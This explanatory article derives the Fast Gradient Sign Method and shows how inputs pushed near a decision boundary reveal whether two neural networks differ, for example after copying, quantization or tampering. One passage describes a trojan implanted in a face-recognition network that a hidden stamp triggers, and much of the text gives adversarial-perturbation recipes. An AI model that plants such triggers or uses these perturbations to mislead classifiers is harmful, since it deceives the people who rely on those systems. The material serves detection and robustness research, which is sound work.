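# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its use in testing whether two neural networks differ near their decision boundaries

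## What are decision boundaries and adversarial examples, and when do two networks behave differently?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) slightly alters a neural network's input to make a wrong answer likely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to produce such inputs with little computation, and used the inputs to train networks that resist them somewhat better. These inputs can also help show whether two networks behave differently. Two networks may give the same answers on nearly all ordinary data but different answers on inputs where the answer depends on a small difference in score.

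People may want such a comparison for several reasons. A company that sells access to a network may suspect that a rival's product is a copy of it. An engineer who compresses a network, or stores its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a phone, needs to know what else has changed. A customer who uses a model on someone else's server cannot inspect it, and the operator may replace it without notice. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) adds the case of a manufacturer whose model runs inside a car or a robot, where an attacker might alter it.

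### From an input to a label

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a grey-scale image, the numbers are the pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. A neural network computes its function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear operation, very often replacing negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that the function is fixed.

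The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, $Z(x)$ stands for the logits of the input $x$, and the rest of the computation is

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)), \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i .$$

The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so people treat them as probabilities. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. If a network gives a photograph the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "horse", the probabilities are about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, and the label is "cat". Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the label is always the class with the largest logit.

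The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the next highest logit. In the example it is 1, which makes "cat" about 2.7 times as probable as "dog". If the margin shrinks to zero, two classes tie for first place and the input lies on the decision boundary, the set of all inputs where such a tie occurs. The boundary divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the network gives every input in a region the same label. If each input had two numbers, the boundary would be a curve, but with 784 it is a 783-dimensional surface that nobody can draw or list point by point.

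An input is a boundary input for a given model if its margin under that model is close to zero. The margin is a difference between scores, not a distance from the boundary. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every margin ten times as large but does not move the boundary or change any label. An input with a margin of 0.5 can therefore be very close to the boundary in one network and well inside a region in another.

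### The gradient with respect to the input

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is on an example. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and biases, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the photograph above, this loss is about 0.35 if the animal is a cat and about 1.35 if it is a dog.

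A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can vary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta J$, gives the slope of the loss for each weight while the image stays fixed. Training uses this gradient to move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, gives the slope for each pixel while the weights stay fixed. If the slope for some pixel is 3, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. The result is approximate because the slope may be quite different a short way from the present image. Backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule, so the input gradient takes about as much computation as one step of training on one image.

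Backpropagation requires a model's weights, which not everyone has. White-box access means access to the model's weights and gradients, while black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and receive outputs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box access more broadly to include knowledge of the training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything in between. Some black-box services return probabilities, and others return only a label. Le Merrer and Trédan assume the service returns only a label, which is harder for the tester, but a method that works in this case also works when the service returns more.

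### Small changes that alter the label

To say that a change to an image is small, we need a measure of its size, called a norm. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change.

The max norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels of the digit image by 0.1 produces a change with a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of 1 in both norms, which is larger than the first change in the max norm but smaller in the Euclidean norm. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for both norms, consider neither a perfect measure of what a person would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues relate the max norm to how images are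 stored. Digital images usually store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than that in every pixel.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported the effect both in small networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs. Random noise did far less damage than the computed perturbations, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and can't be explained by a general fragility to noise.

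Szegedy and colleagues found these directions by optimisation. Carlini and Wagner restate the problem as a search for a new image $x'$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, with every pixel of $x'$ kept between 0 and 1:

$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_{F,l}(x').$$

The first term penalises distance from the original image $x$. The second is the loss with respect to a wrong label $l$ chosen by the experimenter, and it falls as the network gives that label a higher score. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If $c$ is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label, while a value that is too small flips the label but changes the image more than necessary. Since the right value isn't known in advance, the procedure repeats the whole optimisation with different values of $c$ for every image. Each run uses L-BFGS, an algorithm that takes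 many gradient steps. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the resulting examples as "expensive", and the amount of computation was part of the reason they developed FGSM, which needs only one gradient.

Adversarial examples and boundary inputs are different, although the same procedure may produce both. The network mislabels an adversarial example, so if it labeled the original image correctly, the change has moved the image across the decision boundary, possibly well past it into a region where the network is confident in the wrong label. A boundary input has a margin near zero, on either side of the boundary, and the network may label it correctly. A comparison of two networks depends on whether they give an input the same label, and hardly at all on whether that label is correct.

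### When two networks behave differently

Le Merrer and Trédan give an exact criterion for networks that return only labels. Two models $f$ and $g$ are distinguishable if there is at least one input $x$ for which $f(x) \neq g(x)$. A single such input settles the matter. To establish the opposite by testing alone, one would have to try every input, and there are about $10^{1888}$ different 8-bit images of 28 by 28 pixels. In practice a tester picks a finite set $S$ and counts:

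$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } S \text{ with } f(x) \neq g(x)}{\text{number of inputs in } S}.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists "churn" and "jitter" among the names for this measure. The measure ranges from 0, when the two networks' labels always match, to 1, when they never match. Calculating it requires neither the correct labels nor access to the networks' weights.

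The disagreement rate depends on the set of inputs as well as the two networks. For example, two classifiers might each receive a number between 0 and 1 and answer "high" or "low", with the first switching to "high" at 0.50 and the second at 0.52. They would disagree on 2% of numbers spread evenly over the whole range, half of those spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.53, and none above 0.6. A report that two models "disagree on 2% of inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

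With white-box access to both models, comparing their weights is the quickest way to find out whether anyone has changed the file, but it doesn't establish whether the models behave differently, because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight matrices but leaves every output the same. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it also leaves every output the same. Multiplying all the final logits by ten changes the probabilities but not the labels, so a tester who receives only labels could not detect it. Le Merrer and Trédan state the general point that two classifiers with the same boundaries and the same label in each region are indistinguishable to an observer who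 receives only labels, whatever their weights. A comparison of weights can therefore flag a change that has no consequences, and when a change does have consequences, the comparison doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed.

### What test accuracy can miss

Researchers usually evaluate a network by its accuracy on a test set, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. Two networks can have similar accuracy but make mistakes on different examples, because accuracy doesn't measure whether their predictions agree.

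Two networks can have similar accuracy on ordinary test data and still behave very differently on other inputs. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) took VGG-Face, a public network that assigns photographs to 2,622 identities, and implanted a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The trigger was a small semi-transparent stamp, and the altered network was meant to identify any face carrying it as one chosen person. Accuracy on the original test data fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 78.0% to 75.4%. (Le Merrer and Trédan give the loss for this network as 2.35%, but that is the average over the several networks that Liu and colleagues attacked.) On a second collection of faces, which tested whether the network computes similar internal features for two pictures of the same person, the measured accuracy did not fall at all. Other stamp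 designs lowered accuracy more, by up to 22.8 points for the smallest stamp, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can choose a design that lowers it less.

The error rates of the original and altered networks limit how often the two can disagree on the ordinary test photographs, but do not determine the exact rate. Klabunde and colleagues give a formula for these limits. The original network's error rate is 22.0% and the altered network's is 24.6%, so they disagree on between 2.6% (the difference) and 46.6% (the sum) of the photographs. The rate is lowest if the altered network repeats every mistake of the original and adds a few of its own, and highest if no photograph is misclassified by both. The actual rate is probably towards the low end, since the attackers started from the original weights and retrained only some of the layers.

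Liu and colleagues report that when the stamp was added to the original images, the altered network assigned 95.5% of them to the attacker's chosen identity. Unless the stamp also made the original network favour that identity, the two networks disagree on most of the stamped photographs, even though their accuracies on the same photographs without the stamp were very close.

A tester who knew the stamp could expose the trojan with a few queries. The owner of a deployed network does not know the stamp, and may not know that there is a trojan, so the test inputs have to be sensitive to changes that nobody has described in advance. The altered networks' small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests where to find such inputs. Liu and colleagues attributed most of this loss to "borderline cases".

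## How does the Fast Gradient Sign Method construct a perturbation?

An ordinary test set may contain few borderline inputs, so a tester who wants many has to generate them. FGSM starts from an ordinary input and moves it in a direction that makes the network's current label less probable. Finding that direction requires the gradient of one network, the source model, and therefore white-box access to it. The other network only has to return labels.

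### Deriving the step

Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g_i$ for its slope at pixel $i$, and $\eta$ for the change to the image. If the change is small, the first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss approximately:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \eta_i .$$

The expansion omits curvature, so every slope is assumed constant near $x$. Goodfellow and colleagues choose the $\eta$ that maximizes the right-hand side while changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, that is, $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every $i$.

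The first term doesn't depend on $\eta$, which leaves only the sum. The max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one pixel uses up none of the allowance of another, and we can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term $g_i \eta_i$ can be at most $\epsilon |g_i|$. It reaches that value if the pixel moves up by the full epsilon when its slope is positive and down by the full epsilon when its slope is negative. Hence

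$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where the sign function returns +1, −1 or, for a slope of exactly zero, 0. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, or epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its components).

Suppose an image has three pixels, with slopes 3, −0.5 and 0.01, and epsilon is 0.1. The step is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.351. The third pixel moves as far as the first although it contributes almost nothing to the rise. The max norm measures only the largest change, so once one pixel has moved by 0.1, moving the others by 0.1 does not increase the norm.

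The derivation concerns the loss, whereas a comparison of networks depends on the margin. For the cross-entropy loss the two are closely related. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $Z_i$ its logit, then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x Z_i - \nabla_x Z_y \right).$$

Each competing class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. In the earlier cat photograph example, the dog term has about seven times the weight of the horse term. The step therefore mostly reduces the margin, which is the lead of "cat" over "dog", unless the horse logit is far more sensitive to the pixels.

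### The procedure

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, turns the formula into a short program. For one image the computation is:

1. Run the image forward through the source model and compute the loss for a chosen label.
2. Backpropagate the loss as far as the input, to get one slope per pixel.
3. Replace each slope by its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by epsilon.
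5. Add the result to the image.
6. Clip every pixel to the valid range, here 0 to 1.

The 2014 formula has no clipping step. Clipping can matter a good deal because most pixels of a handwritten digit are close to pure black or pure white. A black pixel with a negative slope would move from 0 to −0.1, but clipping returns it to 0, so it contributes nothing to the rise in the loss. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes CleverHans, a library of reference attacks that makes clipping optional. Two experiments can therefore use the same epsilon and still apply different changes, which is one reason Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the software version and every setting of the attack.

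Scaling mistakes are also easy to make. Before many networks receive an image, a program normalises its pixels by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.3081 for Inkawhich's digits. He undoes this normalisation, adds the perturbation, clips the result to the 0-to-1 scale and normalises again. Adding 0.1 directly to the normalised pixels would have changed the brightness by only 0.031, though the signs would still have been right, since dividing by a positive number doesn't alter them. He also switches off dropout, which disables neurons at random during training, so that the gradient comes from the same fixed function that later assigns the labels.

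Inkawhich tested the method on 10,000 test images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 99.1% on the unaltered images to 87.4% at an epsilon of 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2 and 27.2% at 0.25. He reports that the changes start to become visible at about 0.15, though people can still read the digits at 0.3.

The remaining choice is the label $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues used the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend the model's predicted label, for a reason related to adversarial training that is discussed below. The predicted label is also better for comparing two networks, because it requires no labelled data and works on images that the source model misclassifies. If the model classifies a cat as a dog, raising the loss for "cat" may push the image deeper into the dog region, while raising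 the loss for "dog" moves it towards the boundary.

### Choosing a target class or a different norm

Plain FGSM moves an input away from one class without fixing where it should end up. To aim at a particular class $t$, the experimenter lowers the loss for $t$ instead, which reverses the sign of the step:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)).$$

Kurakin and colleagues try two kinds of target, a random class and the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same step, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. With more classes, the steps usually differ, and a tester who wants to reach the nearest boundary has little reason to target the least likely class.

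The sign in the formula comes entirely from the max norm. Suppose the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, and call that limit $r$. Now a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the best use of the allowance is to move each pixel in proportion to its slope:

$$x' = x + r \, \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2}.$$

When the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited to $r$, the predicted rise in the loss is $r$ times the Euclidean norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive both this version and the max-norm version from one rule that gives the best direction for a given limit on the change. The Euclidean version has no sign function, so *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial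 Robustness* (2023) calls the general procedure the Fast Gradient Method and keeps the name FGSM for the max-norm case.

Papers often write epsilon for both limits, but a Euclidean limit of 0.1 is far stricter than a max-norm limit of 0.1, which lets every pixel change by that much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the max-norm limit by the square root of the number of pixels to get a roughly comparable Euclidean limit. For the three-pixel image, that gives $r = 0.173$. The Euclidean step is then about (+0.171, −0.028, +0.001), with a predicted rise of 0.527 against 0.351 for FGSM. The rise is larger because the Euclidean step changes the first pixel by more than the max-norm limit would allow.

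### Why small changes add up

Suppose a two-class classifier computes a linear score from an input's 100 components, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means the first class, and the boundary is where the score equals zero. If an input has a score of 0.5 and epsilon is 0.1, FGSM lowers each component that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each component that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label changes.

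If we again change every component by 0.1 but choose each sign by tossing a coin, each component still moves the score by 0.01, up or down with equal chance, and most of these movements cancel. The total change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$. To reach the boundary, the score would have to fall by five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. Both perturbations have a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 1, and they differ only in their signs.

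For $n$ weights with an average magnitude of $m$, the FGSM step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, while random signs shift it by a standard deviation of $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ if the weights are all the same size. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 in the example, 28 for an MNIST digit, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Unequal weights make the ratio somewhat smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the max norm of the perturbation doesn't grow with the number of inputs $n$, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this requires the weights to stay the same size as $n$ grows, and in practice they shrink. Engineers usually start training with weights whose typical magnitude is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the scores neither explode nor vanish. The effect on the score then grows in proportion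 to $\sqrt{n}$. The 100 weights of size 0.1 fit this pattern, and a matching classifier with 10,000 inputs would have weights of size 0.01. Perturbations with random signs would still change its score with a standard deviation of 0.1, but FGSM would change it by 10.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of deep networks, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows with $\sqrt{n}$ before training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the dependence on input size persisted after training but weakened as they applied stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely).

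For a linear classifier with two classes, the step is also exactly right. Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability, and with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ its loss is

$$J = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)}\right).$$

This loss always rises when $y(w^\top x + b)$ falls, so the most damaging perturbation is the one that lowers that quantity most. The quantity is linear in $x$, so its first-order Taylor expansion is exact, and no perturbation within the max-norm limit raises the loss more than the FGSM step, $\eta = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The step is still optimal with clipping, which only narrows the interval in which each pixel may move. With three or more classes, the argument fails even if every logit is linear, because the loss then depends on several differences between logits, and in general no single step is best for all of them.

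### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the following error rates on FGSM inputs. The confidence column gives the average probability that the network assigned to its wrong labels.

| Classifier | Data | Epsilon | Error on FGSM inputs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
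| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In a maxout network, each hidden neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s, but it was nearly always wrong on images altered by the step that is, in theory, the worst possible one.

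The epsilons in the table are on different scales. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should tolerate a change of that size, as human readers do, because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an epsilon of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

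The paper's best-known demonstration uses a much smaller change. The team added an FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 0.007 to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a Google network for classifying photographs, changed its label to "gibbon". After GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A single picture can't give an error rate, but Kurakin and colleagues later measured one on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train GoogLeNet. FGSM caused errors on about 63% to 69% of the images for epsilons from 2 to 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Increasing epsilon sixteenfold therefore made little difference to the error rate, contrary to what the first-order formula would suggest.

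These networks are long out of date and had not been trained to resist perturbations. The figures show that one gradient was enough to mislead ordinary networks of the time on most inputs, but not how much change was necessary. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. In the 100-weight example, an epsilon of 0.05 would have been enough to bring the input to the boundary.

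### The claim that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Before 2014, researchers had tended to blame the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. But the arithmetic above shows that a linear classifier with enough inputs has adversarial examples, so non-linearity isn't needed to explain them. Engineers also make networks behave linearly on purpose, because such networks are easier to train. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout neuron consists of linear pieces. Even in networks with S-shaped activation functions, engineers try to keep the neurons in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

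"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks behave almost linearly around typical inputs, and its main evidence is that FGSM works. If the loss curved sharply around those inputs, its slope at the original image would be a poor guide to its value some distance away. The paper also describes an experiment that varied epsilon continuously along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The maxout network's logits followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of epsilon. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions that lie in a particular direction, rather than tiny scattered pockets. The paper uses the same idea to explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks.

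A comparison with a less linear model provides similar but less clear evidence. A radial basis function network gives a class a high score only near a stored centre, and the score falls with distance. A shallow network of this type still mislabeled 55.4% of FGSM inputs at an epsilon of 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. Goodfellow and colleagues also built deeper networks with enough non-linearity to resist the perturbation, but these had high error even on their training data. The team concluded that ease of training and resistance to perturbation may be in tension.

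The 2014 hypothesis has some theoretical support. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and random weights, whose label is the sign of a single output. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the output, and that step becomes smaller relative to the input as $d$ grows. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis. However, the theorems cover untrained networks and a step along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and training can make a network much less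 linear.

The success of FGSM is good evidence that the networks of 2014 were linear enough for one step to find errors. It is weaker evidence that this linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples, and some later measurements on trained networks count against that claim. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe FGSM as often "relatively ineffective" at finding the largest loss within the limit, because it uses the slope at one point to predict the loss all around that point.

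### Training on FGSM inputs

Since each FGSM input costs only one extra gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones throughout training. They replaced the usual loss with a weighted average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its perturbed version:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, J(\theta, x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), y).$$

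They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess, and did not tune it. The program keeps recomputing the perturbations from the current weights as the network learns to resist earlier ones. To first order, the loss on the perturbed image is the original loss plus $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, the training therefore amounts to adding a penalty of $\epsilon/2$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient, which teaches the network to keep that gradient small.

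On MNIST, this training reduced the maxout network's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the wrong labels. Its accuracy on ordinary digits also improved slightly. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged a 0.782% error rate on ordinary digits over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. Networks trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM inputs, as one might expect from the coin-toss example, where random signs almost never brought the input near the boundary.

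The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues trained a large ImageNet network, Inception v3, on one-step perturbations aimed at the least likely class. At an epsilon of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy on such inputs rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. When they attacked the network with many small steps towards the same class, accuracy was 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinarily trained network.

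They also found that networks trained on FGSM inputs could label FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, an effect they called "label leaking". A single step computed from the correct label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they built the perturbations without the correct label, so they advised using the predicted label instead.

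An abrupt form of this failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and tested it after each epoch (one pass through the training data) with a ten-step attack. Within a single epoch, accuracy under that attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan also measured the cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over 100 training batches, so after the collapse the sign of the gradient no longer indicated where the network was weak.

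Part of the trouble may be that the step always has the same size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network that had collapsed after training with a fixed epsilon of 8/255. It resisted FGSM well at 6/255 but did much worse at the smaller epsilon of 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on ImageNet, where networks became robust only to the epsilon they had trained on, so they drew epsilon at random for each image. Others add random noise to the image before computing the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues instead adapt the range of step sizes to how quickly the gradient changes between the start and end of the step, and report that this prevented the collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried.

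## Why do inputs near a decision boundary reveal differences between two networks?

A small change to a network can alter a label only where the margin is small, so images that FGSM has moved close to the decision boundary are useful for comparing networks.

### The margin argument

Call the original network A and a slightly changed version of it B. Suppose A gives the input $x$ the label $a$, and let $d_i(x)$ be the amount by which the logit of class $i$ is higher in B than in A. B prefers some other class $b$ only if $b$ has gained on $a$ by more than A's lead:

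$$d_b(x) - d_a(x) \;>\; Z^A_a(x) - Z^A_b(x) \;\ge\; m_A(x).$$

Here $m_A(x)$ is A's margin, and $a$ leads $b$ in A by at least that much. The labels can therefore differ only where some class gains on $a$ by more than $m_A(x)$.

In the cat photograph example, A's logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "horse", so the margin is 1. If B's logits are 1.7, 1.2 and −1, "dog" has gained 0.5 relative to "cat" and the label is still "cat". If they are 1.4, 1.5 and −1, "dog" has gained 1.1, which is more than the margin, so the label changes to "dog". Adding 3 to all the logits would not change the label, because the differences between them would stay the same.

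If no logit changes by more than $\eta$, one class can gain at most $2\eta$ on another, when one logit falls by $\eta$ and the other rises by $\eta$. The label therefore cannot change where the margin exceeds $2\eta$. Kiseleva (2026) states this rule for correctly labelled inputs in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves the same rule for probabilities, showing that the label stays the same if every class probability changes by less than half the gap between the top two. Under either rule, a small margin makes a change of label possible but not certain, since B may have raised the score of the class that was already ahead.

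To convert a margin into a distance from the boundary, Kiseleva divides by the length of the gradient. If $g = Z_a - Z_b$ is the gap between two classes, then to first order

$$\text{distance to the boundary} \approx \frac{|g_A(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x g_A(x) \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{shift of the boundary} \approx \frac{|g_B(x) - g_A(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x g_A(x) \rVert_2}.$$

Suppose network A's top two scores differ by 0.5 at some input, and the gradient of this gap has length 10. The decision boundary is then about 0.05 away. If network B's gap is 0.1 smaller, its boundary is about 0.01 closer, so both networks give the input the same label. If the gradient had length 1 instead, the same change in the gap would move the boundary by about 0.1. A given change in the gap therefore moves the boundary furthest where the gap varies slowly with the input.

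With two classes, A and B disagree exactly on the inputs between A's decision boundary and B's. These inputs form a strip whose width varies from place to place. If the strip is thin, few ordinary inputs fall inside it, but an input very close to A's boundary has a good chance of doing so.

### Two boundaries five degrees apart

Two linear classifiers in the plane show how large the effect can be. Their boundaries cross at the origin at an angle of 5 degrees. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so their two coordinates are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the chance that an input lands in a wedge depends only on the wedge's angle. The classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges of 5 degrees each, which together cover 10 of the 360 degrees, so they disagree on 2.8% of ordinary inputs.

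Now suppose the inputs are close to A's boundary. Take that boundary as the horizontal axis, with each input 0.01 above it and its horizontal position $t$ drawn from the same Gaussian. B's boundary slopes upwards at 5 degrees, so its height at $t$ is $t \tan 5^\circ$, or $0.0875\,t$. The two classifiers disagree if B's boundary passes above the input, which happens when $t$ is greater than 0.114. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 0.114 about 45% of the time, so the classifiers disagree on about 45% of these inputs, sixteen times the rate on ordinary inputs.

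For an input at height $h$, the chance of disagreement is $\Phi(-h/\tan 5^\circ)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

| Distance from A's boundary | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.03% |
| Ordinary inputs, at all distances | 2.8% |

The rate can't exceed 50% in this example, however close the inputs are to the boundary, because B's boundary lies above A's on one side of the origin and below it on the other. Inputs more than about 0.17 from the boundary are worse at revealing differences than ordinary inputs, because some ordinary inputs happen to be closer. Pushing inputs well past the boundary may therefore make the test less sensitive than using the original data.

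Smaller changes take inputs closer to the boundary to detect. If the angle is 0.1 degrees instead of 5, the two classifiers disagree on 0.06% of ordinary inputs and practically never on inputs 0.01 from A's boundary. At a distance of 0.001, they disagree on 28% of inputs.

Disagreement also concentrates near the boundary in higher dimensions. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) considers linear classifiers in any number of dimensions whose boundaries pass through the centre of the data. For a broad family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian, it proves that the disagreement rate is at least proportional to the angle between the boundaries, and that nearly all the disagreement lies in a band around either boundary, with a width proportional to the angle. In the 5-degree example, about 99% of the disagreement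 lies within 0.2 of A's boundary, in a band that contains only 16% of ordinary inputs. Balcan and Long use the theorem to justify requesting labels only for examples near the current boundary, to reduce the number of labels a learning algorithm needs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their decision boundaries are curved, but the margin argument doesn't require a straight boundary. Similarly, for language models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) shows that inputs for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token permit powerful tests for change.

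### How many queries a tester needs

Suppose each query has a chance $p$ of producing a disagreement, and the queries are independent. The chance that $s$ queries all produce agreement is $(1-p)^s$. To see at least one disagreement with a confidence above $c$, the tester needs this chance to be below $1-c$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\log(1-p)$ is negative, gives the formula that Le Merrer and Trédan use:

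$$s > \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

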